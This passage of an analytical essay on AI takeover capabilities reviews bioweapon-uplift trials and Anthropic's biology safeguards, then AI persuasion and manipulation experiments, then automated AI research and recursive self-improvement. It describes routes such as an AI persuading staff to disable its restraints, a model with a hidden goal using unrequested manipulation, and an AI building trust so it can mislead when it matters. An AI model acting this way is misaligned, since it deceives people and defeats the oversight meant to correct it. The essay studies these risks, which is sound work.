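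Nobody produced a plan without critical errors. Anthropic had decided beforehand that an average below 1.8 critical errors would be notable. The model working alone averaged 4.0, about as good as the biologists who were using it. This fits the finding that novices often added nothing to the AI's answers.

In the second trial, ten biologists used the model to plan a biological catastrophe. Outside experts judged that none of the plans was both likely to succeed and greatly improved by the model, whereas specialists could consistently produce largely feasible plans. So in April 2026 a model could beat virologists at answering difficult questions about their own work and still fall short of the best humans at the larger task of judging what would work. This weakens the inference from test scores to the claim that AI already satisfies premise 2 in biology.

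### Why test scores and laboratory results diverge

The two large studies both tested novices and used leading models from around the middle of 2025, so better AI can't explain why one found a fourfold improvement and the other found almost nothing. The difference must come mostly from the tasks and from how each study measured success.

Hong and colleagues point out that benchmarks don't measure the skills a novice needs to use a model's help in a laboratory. A test question supplies a clear description of a problem and a list of possible answers. In a laboratory, the novice has to notice that there is a problem, work out which details matter, describe them to the model, and recognise a bad answer. They also need the physical skill to carry out the advice, and even a perfect explanation might not give them that skill.

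The VCT covers practical know-how, but only the part that experts can put into words and pictures. Epoch AI notes that the test's questions often explicitly rely on tacit knowledge, which people gain from experience and find hard to write down. Answering such questions is impressive, but a person who reads the answer still lacks the experience.

The studies also measured success differently. Tests gave credit for each correct answer, but a laboratory project counted only if it was finished. Real help with many small problems can therefore leave the completion rate almost unchanged, at least over eight weeks.

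Some of the gap could close without any improvement in the models' knowledge of biology. Novices who do worse than the AI they are using could learn to use it better, and developers could make models that prompt users for missing information or detect more problems on their own. Automated laboratories could reduce the need for manual skill. The laboratory trial's result is the best public evidence about novices in a real laboratory, but the models it tested are more than a year behind those of December 2026, so a new trial could have a different result.

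None of these trials measured how much AI helps trained biologists in the laboratory. Trained biologists already have the manual skills that novices lack and are better at spotting bad advice, so the gap between test scores and practical results could be much smaller for them. But they also need less help, so the same model might add less to what they can do. It is hard to know which effect is larger without a trial.

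### Safeguards adopted before the evidence was clear

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards than any of its previous models, although the company hadn't determined whether the model needed them. The safeguards included classifiers, which are separate AI systems that check requests and answers and block a narrow range of material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic also limited data transfers to make the model's weights harder to steal, since a thief could run the model without the classifiers.

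The reasoning behind this was sound, because unnecessary safeguards cost money and annoy researchers, while missing ones could contribute to an irreversible catastrophe. AI Frontiers adds that good safeguards take months to build, so a company that waits for proof of danger will have a dangerous model in public use while it builds them. According to the Center for AI Safety, xAI also added safeguards after the VCT results came out.

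Anthropic greatly broadened its restrictions in June 2026, when it released Claude Fable 5, the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5 but with safeguards for general use. Anthropic said it was no longer certain that blocking a narrow set of weapons questions was enough, because models had become better at real scientific work and it was concerned about well-resourced attackers. It therefore had a weaker model answer most requests about biology and chemistry, and expected this to affect many harmless requests.

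Two months later, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced changes that cut these switches to a weaker model by about 85% in testing. The stronger model could now help people with things like understanding their symptoms or studying biology. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model.

Good and bad uses often look alike. Anthropic notes, for example, that scientists can't make a live vaccine without growing the pathogen it protects against, so a filter strict enough to stop a skilled attacker will also stop many vaccine researchers. Anthropic therefore checks who is asking. By November 2026, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*, life scientists could apply for access to its most capable biology model, but only after the company had vetted their organisation.

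Anthropic's risk assessments grew less reassuring over the same period. In June the company judged that Mythos 5 could not yet replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It also thought that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September it concluded that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon, though the model still could not replace the rare experts.

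These statements go further than the 2025 laboratory trial would support, though they are about much newer models. They also rest heavily on expert judgement and on tests done at a computer. They seem to be good grounds for caution, but they do not demonstrate that anyone could now make a biological weapon with AI help. Anthropic has a commercial reason to make its models sound powerful, but its willingness to lose customers by blocking their biology questions suggests that the concern is genuine.

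Safeguards of this kind cover only the models whose developers use them. A developer that publishes a model's weights can't vet everyone who downloads them or check every request, and the best models with published weights are only months behind the strongest closed ones. Restricting access therefore gains time, which AI Frontiers suggests governments should use to stockpile protective equipment and prepare to respond quickly to outbreaks. These preparations would help against a pandemic of any origin.

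The classifiers are also meant to stop people who intend harm, not a model with harmful goals of its own. Such a model would already have the knowledge, so its main obstacle would be the laboratory work.

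## Persuasion

An AI system could try to get people to do laboratory work it needs done. It may also need people to trust its advice, or at least leave it running. *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm et al., 2025) describes a commonly proposed route from persuasion to loss of control, in which an AI influences people to disable or bypass the mechanisms that restrain it and so gains more freedom to act unmonitored. The paper adds that experts disagree about how likely this is.

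Persuasion is fairly easy to test on real people, and more than 100,000 have taken part in experiments on it since 2024. Most of these experiments measured whether a few minutes of conversation changed a stranger's political opinions. Using them as evidence about takeover requires explaining how changing those opinions relates to persuading someone to act, such as getting a technician to unlock a door.

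### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) divides persuasion by how it works. Rational persuasion gives people reasons and evidence, and succeeds only if these survive scrutiny. Manipulation bypasses people's ability to reason, for instance by exploiting a bias. The paper treats deception as a special case of manipulation. A chatbot that wants a customer to renew a subscription could use rational persuasion by pointing out how often the customer uses it, manipulation by playing on the customer's loneliness, or deception by falsely claiming the price will rise.

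An AI could do great harm with honest arguments as well as with manipulation. If it used only true statements to convince a government to hand over control of something important, the government would still have lost control. A defence that looks only for lies would miss this. An attempt at manipulation can also fail and change nothing. The European Union's AI Act bans certain manipulative techniques only if they cause or are likely to cause significant harm, whereas Akbulut and colleagues also count the attempt itself as a harm, because it disrespects a person's ability to decide for themselves.

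### One person or many

A small shift among millions of voters can change the result of a close election, and it hardly matters which voters change their minds. Most takeover scenarios instead require a particular person, with access to a server, a laboratory or a budget, to do something that could get them fired or imprisoned.

Average effects are poor evidence of how much a conversation can influence any one person. If a conversation moves opinion by an average of 10 points on a 100-point scale, everyone may have moved by 10 points, or one person in five may have moved by 50 and the rest not at all. The second pattern is more worrying if an AI needs only one accomplice, although even someone whose opinion changes a lot may not act on it.

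Being able to talk to many people helps an AI find an accomplice only if many people could do the job. Suppose one person in 1,000 would agree to some harmful request. An AI that could ask any 1,000 people would have about a 63% chance of at least one agreeing, but if only 20 people had the access it needed, its chance would be about 2%. Anyone who refuses might also report the request. If each person asked had a 10% chance of reporting it, the AI would have only about a 12% chance of asking all 20 without being reported.

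Persuading as well as the most skilled humans can be enough to get individuals to do things that could seriously harm them. Intelligence services recruit employees of rival governments, and fraudsters talk people into emptying their savings accounts. But recruiters and fraudsters choose their targets carefully, may spend months on them, and often fail. Intelligence services can also offer money or protection, so their success doesn't depend only on what they say.

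### Experiments on political opinion

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*, reports the largest experiments on AI persuasion. About 77,000 adults in the UK rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with one of 19 language models, and rated it again. The researchers instructed the models to argue for a particular position on one of 707 issues. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

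Conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The average version of the AI moved opinion by 9.4 points relative to the control group. The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions moved it by an estimated 15.9 points, or 26.5 points among people who had initially disagreed. Talking to a model was 41% to 52% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message that the same model had written.

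People tend to have firmer views about presidential candidates than about policy details, so elections are a harder test. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested AI persuasion in elections in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (*Nature*, 2025). According to *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, a commentary in *Science*, more than 5,800 people in the United States, Canada and Poland talked to a model about candidates, and another 500 about a local ballot measure in the United States.

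*AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that about six minutes with a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters' ratings of the candidates 3.9 points towards her. This doesn't mean that 3.9% of them would have switched their votes. The participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, and Nature Asia (2025) notes that it is unclear whether such effects would carry over to real politics.

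### Comparisons with people

Three sets of experiments directly compared the persuasiveness of AI and humans. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people debate either GPT-4 or another participant for ten minutes. In half of the debates, the opponent received basic facts about the person, such as age, education and political affiliation.

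*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi et al., 2025) describes an experiment in which quiz takers were paid a bonus for correct answers while a partner tried to talk them into either the right answer or the wrong one. The partner was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who was paid a bonus for succeeding. A follow-up study tested the Chinese model DeepSeek v3.

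The newest of the three is *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026). The researchers tested seven models on the minimum wage and university fees for illegal immigrants, in two experiments with 19,145 people in total. They compared the earlier models with campaign videos lasting 30 to 60 seconds. A technical fault left the minimum wage video blank, so they used an adjusted figure from an earlier study for that issue.

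| Study | AI system | Human comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salvi and colleagues | GPT-4 without personal data | Opponent in a live debate | No clear difference |
| Salvi and colleagues | GPT-4 with personal data | Opponent without personal data | AI ahead, with 81% higher odds of greater agreement |
| Liu and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Persuader paid for success | AI ahead: people gave its answer 67.5% of the time, against 59.9% |
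| Liu and colleagues | DeepSeek v3 | Persuader paid for success | No clear difference: 62.6% against 59.3% |
| Chen and colleagues | Four models from 2025 | Campaign video on immigration | AI ahead: 20.3 points against 13.5 |
| Chen and colleagues | Four models from 2025 | Earlier result for a minimum wage video | AI ahead: 13.6 points against 5.9 |

The quiz percentages include people who would have given the persuader's answer anyway, so the share of questions people got right shows the effect of persuasion more clearly. People who took the quiz alone answered 70.2% correctly. This fell to 55.1% when Claude argued for the wrong answer and to 62.4% when a paid human did. Claude therefore lowered accuracy about twice as much as the humans did, though most answers were still correct. DeepSeek was also more persuasive than the humans when arguing for wrong answers, but not overall.

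None of these studies compares AI with the best human persuaders. The paid persuaders in the quiz were ordinary people recruited online, who wrote an average of 14 words per question while Claude wrote 70. The campaign videos were professional work, but the chatbots had more time with each person, typically writing more than 600 words over seven turns, so the comparison doesn't show that a chatbot would beat a skilled canvasser with the same amount of time. Akbulut and colleagues, summarising earlier research, say that models can be more persuasive than political consultants, which is closer to top human performance. But consultants specialise in moving voters, and an AI that needed an accomplice would need the skills of a recruiter or a fraudster.

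### What makes a model more persuasive

Larger models were somewhat more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues gave a set of open models identical training for conversation and found that each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model added about 1.8 points to its persuasive effect. Among models that AI companies had finished training themselves, they found no reliable relationship between size and persuasiveness. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, which were probably much larger.

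Later training mattered more than scale. Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points, slightly more than the 3.2 points that Hackenburg and colleagues would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power. They also trained a second model to pick the most persuasive of several possible replies, which made open-weight models 2.3 points more persuasive on average. This raised one small open-weight model from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. So an actor with modest resources might not need one of the strongest models to persuade people.

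The newest models don't show a clear jump either. Chen and colleagues conclude that recent gains in general capability have made models substantially more persuasive, based partly on their previous work, in which an older model only matched campaign advertisements. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved opinion about as much in their second experiment as Claude Sonnet 4 had in their first, though the two experiments differed in which side the models argued. Claude models generally came first in both experiments, and Grok 4 came last overall among the four models in the second. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) also found, in *Reasoning or Rambling?*, that using a more capable persuader made little difference when AI agents tried to persuade one another. These results fit poorly with the assumption that persuasiveness rises in step with overall intelligence.

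Personalisation had a smaller effect than many people feared. GPT-4 clearly beat human debaters only when it had personal data, but Salvi and colleagues held just 50 debates in each of their 12 conditions, so the true advantage in odds could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 161%. In the much larger UK experiments, personalisation added only 0.4 points on average and never more than one. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. These studies used fairly basic data, such as demographics and a short statement of opinion, whereas an assistant that had read someone's messages for a year would know far more about them.

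Models' instructions also affected how persuasive they were. Hackenburg and colleagues tested several strategies, and telling models to provide facts and evidence worked best. It moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for telling them simply to be as persuasive as possible. Telling them to appeal to the person's moral values was less effective than the simple instruction. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and the number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasiveness between versions of the AI.

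Chen and colleagues used the same instruction to provide facts and got a different result. It made Claude and Grok more persuasive but reduced GPT-5's effect from 20.4 points to 11.0, and it made no difference overall. Conversations they rated as having more sources and numbers were no more persuasive. Persuasion was most strongly associated with suggesting a concrete action, such as signing a petition. These correlations may not be causal, since a chatbot may suggest action when the person already seems to agree. Still, it is too early to conclude that facts are what make AI persuasive in general.

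### The cost in accuracy

The instructions and training that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Across the UK experiments, 81% of the models' claims were more accurate than not, according to automated checks that agreed well with professional fact-checkers. But when Hackenburg and colleagues told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to focus on facts, the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. In the most persuasive combinations, models made about 22 claims per conversation, and almost 30% were inaccurate.

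The false claims don't seem to be the reason people were persuaded. Telling a model to make up information increased its inaccurate claims by 2.5 percentage points but didn't make it significantly more persuasive. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* likewise reports that chatbots were equally persuasive whether or not their claims were true. It seems more likely that the false claims appear because a model asked for many facts runs out of accurate ones.

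A model can persuade people without lying, so making models honest wouldn't make them harmless. When a model does make false claims, listeners often can't tell which ones they are. Lin and colleagues found that models supporting right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims than those supporting left-wing ones. According to a commentary quoted by Nature Asia, such inaccuracies appeared even when the models were explicitly instructed to be truthful.

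### From opinions to actions

The March 2026 study by Akbulut and colleagues is closer to what takeover scenarios require, because it measured what people did as well as what they thought. It comes from Google DeepMind, which decided to track manipulation as a serious risk after OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion. The 10,101 participants, in the United States, the United Kingdom and India, made choices about public policy, investments or health supplements. Some talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of steering them towards one option, and others read cards with arguments for one side.

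Afterwards, participants could act on their choice, for instance by signing a petition, donating part of a bonus of about $3, or staking a smaller bonus on their investment strategy. They didn't know that the organisations and products were fictional, so the decisions felt real.

The results varied widely by subject. In finance, people who talked to the model were more likely than those who read the cards to change their minds and to stake money. In public policy, they were more likely to change their minds and sign a petition, but not significantly more likely to donate. In health, the model changed some minds when instructed to manipulate, but had no significant effect on either action. Participants found it repetitive and less helpful on health, perhaps because of its built-in safeguards, and the health cards were also unusually convincing.

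Results also differed between countries, especially between India and the other two. So one successful test of persuasion is weak evidence that the same model could persuade other people or succeed on another subject, and even weaker evidence that it could persuade a trained engineer who has reason to be suspicious.

Crude manipulation didn't seem to help much. A model explicitly told to use manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear or guilt, used at least one in 30.3% of its replies on public policy, compared with 8.8% for a model given only the hidden goal. Yet the two were usually about equally effective. Conversations with appeals to fear or guilt tended to change people's minds less, while those that disparaged other groups tended to change them more. A model that manipulates often may therefore be less dangerous than one that manipulates rarely but effectively, so a developer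 has to measure both frequency and effectiveness.

### Whether models will attempt harmful persuasion

A persuasive model might still refuse to use that ability for harm. Kowal and colleagues used the Attempt to Persuade Eval (APE) to test how willing models are to try persuading someone. Its 600 statements range from harmless facts and opinions to conspiracy theories, claims that would undermine human control over AI, and calls for serious violence. Each model is told to persuade a user who strongly disagrees. Another AI plays the user, so nobody is exposed to the arguments. Whether the model tried to persuade the user is judged by a third AI, whose judgements matched those of human reviewers 84% of the time.

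Every model tried to persuade on the harmless topics. Only Claude 3.5 Haiku and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini refused to argue for undermining human control. On the clearly harmful topics, Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro tried to persuade in about 30% of cases. GPT-4o tried in 59%, even though it refused every request to help directly with the same acts. Its developer had apparently taught it not to assist with violence without teaching it that persuading someone else to commit violence is just as bad.

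All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may refuse more often. The test also measures obedience to an explicit instruction, which matters most when people misuse a model. Kowal and colleagues acknowledge that a misaligned AI might behave very differently, for example by slowly building trust or giving subtly bad advice. The Google DeepMind study provides slightly better evidence about misaligned behavior. Its model with only a hidden goal sometimes used manipulative techniques that nobody had asked for, despite an instruction not to deceive people, although people had still given it the goal.

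The models almost never refuse to attempt ordinary political persuasion. Chen and colleagues recorded a single refusal in experiments that required thousands of attempts.

### Small shifts and costly requests

These results leave room to doubt that persuasion contributes much to an existential danger. The experiments measured changes of opinion in people who had agreed to take part, and these changes fade. After a month, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect in the UK remained, so a shift of 10 points would have shrunk to around 4. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* found that roughly a third of the effect remained after more than a month. That is quite durable for a conversation of a few minutes, but someone persuaded to join a conspiracy would not be very useful if they lost two-thirds of their conviction within weeks.

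Attention is another limit. Hackenburg and colleagues think it may be the most important one, because long conversations full of information persuade best, and people may not choose to have them outside a study. Their participants continued for an average of seven turns when they could have stopped after two and still been paid, but they had already set aside the time.

People also seem harder to persuade when more is at stake. GPT-4's advantage over human debaters was no longer statistically significant on topics where people held strong opinions, although that comparison involved few debates. In the Google DeepMind study, the model was better at persuading people to sign petitions than to give up a dollar or two. A potential accomplice asked to betray an employer would risk far more than that, and would usually have time to think, consult a friend, or tell the security team.

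I think these points rule out a simple inference from opinion experiments to takeover.

### Scale, trust and dependence

Those who worry about persuasion reply that short experiments leave out advantages an AI could have. It could talk to millions of people at once, form relationships that last for years, and advise people who have come to depend on it.

The evidence is strongest for persuasion at scale. Running a conversation is cheap, even small models can be persuasive, and a shift of a few percentage points could decide a close election. Getting people's attention is also easier for an assistant they already consult every day. Chen and colleagues worry that someone who gained control of such a system could use it for mass persuasion. That could help a small group take power. But reaching many people doesn't help much when only a few can provide what the AI needs, and a campaign aimed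 at millions would be hard to hide.

The experiments provide less evidence about long relationships, because the conversations lasted minutes and Akbulut and colleagues leave companionship and romance to future research. The closest evidence comes from the ten-question quiz. Claude started about 13 points more persuasive than the human persuaders but lost roughly one point with each further question, while the humans stayed level. Quiz takers followed Claude's suggestions 60.5% of the time after confidently rejecting one of its wrong answers, compared with 72.6% otherwise. They did not lose trust in human persuaders in this way.

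This suggests that familiarity can make people more resistant. However, Claude argued for the wrong answer about half of the time, which a sensible manipulator would avoid. Its persuasiveness did not decline significantly on questions where it argued for the right answer. An AI that gave good advice for months and misled people only once, when it mattered, would give them far less reason to distrust it. The quiz did not measure how well that would work, but its results suggest that trust depends on an AI's having a good record, which a patient system could build.

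People's dependence on an AI may matter more than its skill at arguing. If managers approve an AI's recommendations without checking them, as in Sotala's scenario of a company that follows its AI adviser, the AI hardly needs to persuade anyone. A request that gave it more access would look like all the others, and the person who agreed to it wouldn't feel they were giving up much. A developer could score a model as an unremarkable persuader and still misjudge how much influence it would have once people relied on it.

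## AI research

An AI system that is good at AI research finds better ways to train models, runs experiments, and repairs the software that models run on. This work harms nobody directly, but it might help to build another system that can design a virus or talk a technician into opening a door, even if the first system can't do either.

Developers don't want their models to escape, but they openly want them to be able to do AI research, and they supply the chips, data and permission. An escaped model would struggle to pay for enough hardware for this work, so AI research is most likely to matter inside the company that built the model. As a result, there is a lot of evidence about this capability, though much of it comes from companies with commercial reasons to keep the details secret.

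### From Good's argument to automated research

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine far better than any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He thought the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided people could keep it under control.

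Good's argument starts with a machine that is already superintelligent, but later versions assume less capability. Bostrom's "intelligence amplification" requires exceptional ability in only one activity, and current accounts start with AI systems that do an AI company's work about as well as its staff do, but faster and in greater numbers. People in the field call the resulting loop recursive self-improvement, or RSI.

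The term "recursive self-improvement" is slightly misleading, because a model usually doesn't improve itself. It helps to train a successor with different weights and perhaps different goals. Like its developers, a misaligned model would therefore face the problem of making a more capable system share its goals. It might try to pass its goals on, or it might avoid helping. Companies have good commercial reasons to run this loop, so it can happen even if no AI seeks it.

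Anthropic acknowledges in *When AI builds itself* that full recursive self-improvement might raise the risk of people losing control over AI. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, described the growing dangers of faster progress and called for a voluntary slowdown (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*).

### A model of the feedback loop

Better software makes AI researchers more productive, but each further improvement is usually harder to find. Whether software progress speeds up or slows down depends on which effect is stronger. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson examined this in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought.

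Let r be the number of times software quality doubles for each doubling of the total research effort since the field began. Software quality here means roughly how much useful AI work a given set of chips can do. Suppose AI does all the research and the amount of hardware stays fixed.

To double software quality, total effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much new effort as the one before. But the AI researchers now run on software that is twice as good, so they supply effort twice as fast. Therefore

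time for the next doubling ÷ time for the last doubling = 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^((1−r)/r)

Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if it is below 1. If r = 2, the next doubling needs about 1.41 times as much effort, but the AI researchers supply it at twice the rate, so it takes about 0.71 times as long. If r = 0.5, the next doubling needs four times as much effort and takes twice as long.

| r | Effort needed for the next doubling | Time needed for the next doubling | Length of the fourth doubling if the first takes 12 months |
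|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 times | 2 times | 96 months |
| 1 | 2 times | The same | 12 months |
| 1.2 | 1.78 times | 0.89 times | 8.5 months |
| 1.4 | 1.64 times | 0.82 times | 6.6 months |
| 2 | 1.41 times | 0.71 times | 4.2 months |

With r = 2 and a first doubling of 12 months, software would become about a thousand times better in 40 months, and the tenth doubling would take only 16 days. Taken literally, the formula gives infinitely many doublings before the end of the 41st month. That can't happen, because there must be some limit to what a fixed set of chips can do, and r will fall as software approaches it. The model describes whether the loop accelerates, not how far it would go.

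Published estimates of r are mostly a little above 1 and very uncertain. Eth and Davidson relied heavily on an analysis of image-recognition software by the research group Epoch AI, which estimated r at about 1.4. Forethought's central estimate for AI research was about 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. At the bottom of that range, each doubling would take nearly three times as long as the last, so the loop would stall almost at once.

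Even at 1.2, progress would be less dramatic than the word "explosion" suggests, since ten doublings would take a little over six years, compared with ten years at a steady pace. But this leaves out the jump in speed when AI takes over the research. Davidson and Tom Houlden included that jump in a later Forethought paper. They estimated about a 60% chance that full automation would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into less than one.

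The model assumes that AI does all the research. As of December 2026, people still do some of it, and the work they do can delay the rest.

### Code, experiments and choosing what to study

Of the tasks in AI research, AI systems have advanced most in writing code. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day as they had between 2021 and 2024. Research output need not have grown as much, because coding is only part of the job, as METR (2026) explained in July. If a standard economic formula called Cobb-Douglas gives coding and everything else equal weight, eight times as much code with everything else unchanged multiplies a researcher's output by √8, or about 2.8. Every model METR tried gave a factor above 2, assuming that the new code is as good and as concise as the old.

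Benchmark scores may overstate how good AI-written code is. A study summarised in METR's *Notes* found that maintainers of software projects would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed a well-known benchmark's automatic tests. The study dates from March 2026, and the models have improved since.

AI's contribution to running experiments is harder to measure. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that its researchers were each running more experiments than at any time since records began in January 2025, but the company also had far more computing power. AI agents in its research organisation put in 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour, though an agent's workday may not be worth as much as a person's. A better sign that AI helps is that researchers sought less help from one another. Attendance fell at sessions that several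 teams held to help colleagues with failed experiments, and one team ended its sessions.

There is much less evidence that AI chooses what to study. OpenAI sorted its agents' work into six phases: deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. High-level planning made up a tiny share of what the agents wrote. OpenAI says people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas and results are worth pursuing.

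OpenAI updated its figures in November in a second report, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026). OpenAI estimated how often agents finished tasks without help, grouping the tasks by how long a person would need. Success varied greatly with the type of work. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents succeeded 79% of the time when monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time when writing the code that serves models to users. So although AI now writes a great deal of code, it has not mastered every kind of coding.

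In September, Anthropic published a broader estimate that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision. This figure is less reliable than a count of completed tasks because it is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models. It also measures something different, since leading work implies at least some say in how it goes, while an agent can complete a task unaided even if someone else thought of it.

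| Measure | Earlier figure | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development led by Claude (Anthropic) | Under 1%, February 2026 | 26%, August 2026 |
| Tasks of two to four hours completed unaided (OpenAI) | 23%, March 2026 | 46%, October 2026 |
| Tasks of four to eight hours completed unaided (OpenAI) | 13%, March 2026 | 35%, October 2026 |

All three figures rose quickly, but they don't measure how much faster AI itself is improving. An agent that fails half the time can be extremely useful if its user can recognise failures at a glance and try again, but it saves almost no time if checking the work takes as long as doing it.

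### Time horizons

METR's time horizons are a more standardised measure of what AI agents can do. METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then has an AI agent attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time a human needs. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured in human time, at which its predicted chance of success is 50%.

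In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR reported that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025 and up to 27 hours in November 2026, on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. METR needed the new tasks because it considered measurements above 16 hours on the old set unreliable.

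METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long an agent can work on its own. Agents usually finish much faster than people do. A model's chance of success also varies among tasks of the same length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean a 50% chance on every two-hour task. METR tested GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes, on tasks of roughly that length. The model always succeeded at about a third of them, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

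The human times are also those of skilled people who are new to the project, such as contractors. Someone who had worked on it for a year would often be much faster, so a 27-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model can replace an experienced researcher for more than three working days. At this rate of doubling, the horizon would take about two months to grow from 27 hours to 40, which TakeOverBench counts as 100%, though nothing in particular has to happen at that point.

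METR's time horizons cover only tasks whose answers a computer can check, which is the more important limit for automated research. Models did much worse when METR tested them on tasks that need judgement. In one test, models designed new evaluations for AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing evaluations is a normal part of AI research, so at least one part of the job was still well beyond the best public models in November 2026.

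### Whether AI progress is already accelerating

METR's time horizons measure what models can do. To find out whether AI was also speeding up the development of better models, METR sent staff to Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August to October 2026. They reviewed internal data on model performance, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

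Most of the public case rests on an index that combines scores from many benchmarks into a single number. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Anthropic's scores on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the data, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other developers. METR would not be surprised if the true figure for Anthropic were nearer 1.3 or 3.

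METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the explanation, though it thinks factors other than AI probably played a larger role in late 2025. One such factor may be the introduction of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI capability, apparently because of these models. A new kind of model can speed up progress even if AI did none of the research behind it.

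METR's 80% is difficult to check because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. The public case is weaker without that evidence, though METR adds that much of it was open to several interpretations. Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that someone who looked only at released models could see a single jump when Claude Mythos appeared and no other change in pace. Anthropic's unreleased models make that reading much harder to defend.

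A factor of two may sound modest for a company whose staff use AI all day. But Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that it implies a far larger speed-up of the researchers themselves. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but was not involved in the assessment. Her argument has three steps:

1. AI progress comes from better methods and from more computing power for training. If each normally contributes half, and computing power grows no faster than before, then methods must improve three times as fast for overall progress to double. Cotra allows for a factor of two to three.
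2. Better methods come from researchers' labour and from experiments, which also need computing power. If the two matter equally and combine according to the Cobb-Douglas formula, tripling the rate of discovery without extra computing power takes 3², or nine, times as much labour. A factor of two would take four times as much.
3. Faster progress also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so the speed-up has to keep growing just to hold the new pace. After several months of this, Cotra guesses that it is now about tenfold.

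Anthropic's staff say that internal models make them about 12 times as productive, which is surprisingly close to the tenfold figure. However, staff surveys are weak evidence. In its May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) objected to the company's reliance on one, partly because METR's own research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. The tenfold figure also depends on the second step's assumption that labour and computing power matter equally. If labour mattered more, a smaller speed-up would explain the same progress.

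In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe through automated research, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In early November Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, while Cotra concluded from METR's findings that it already had. On 10 November the company amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

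### Limits on computing power and experiment time

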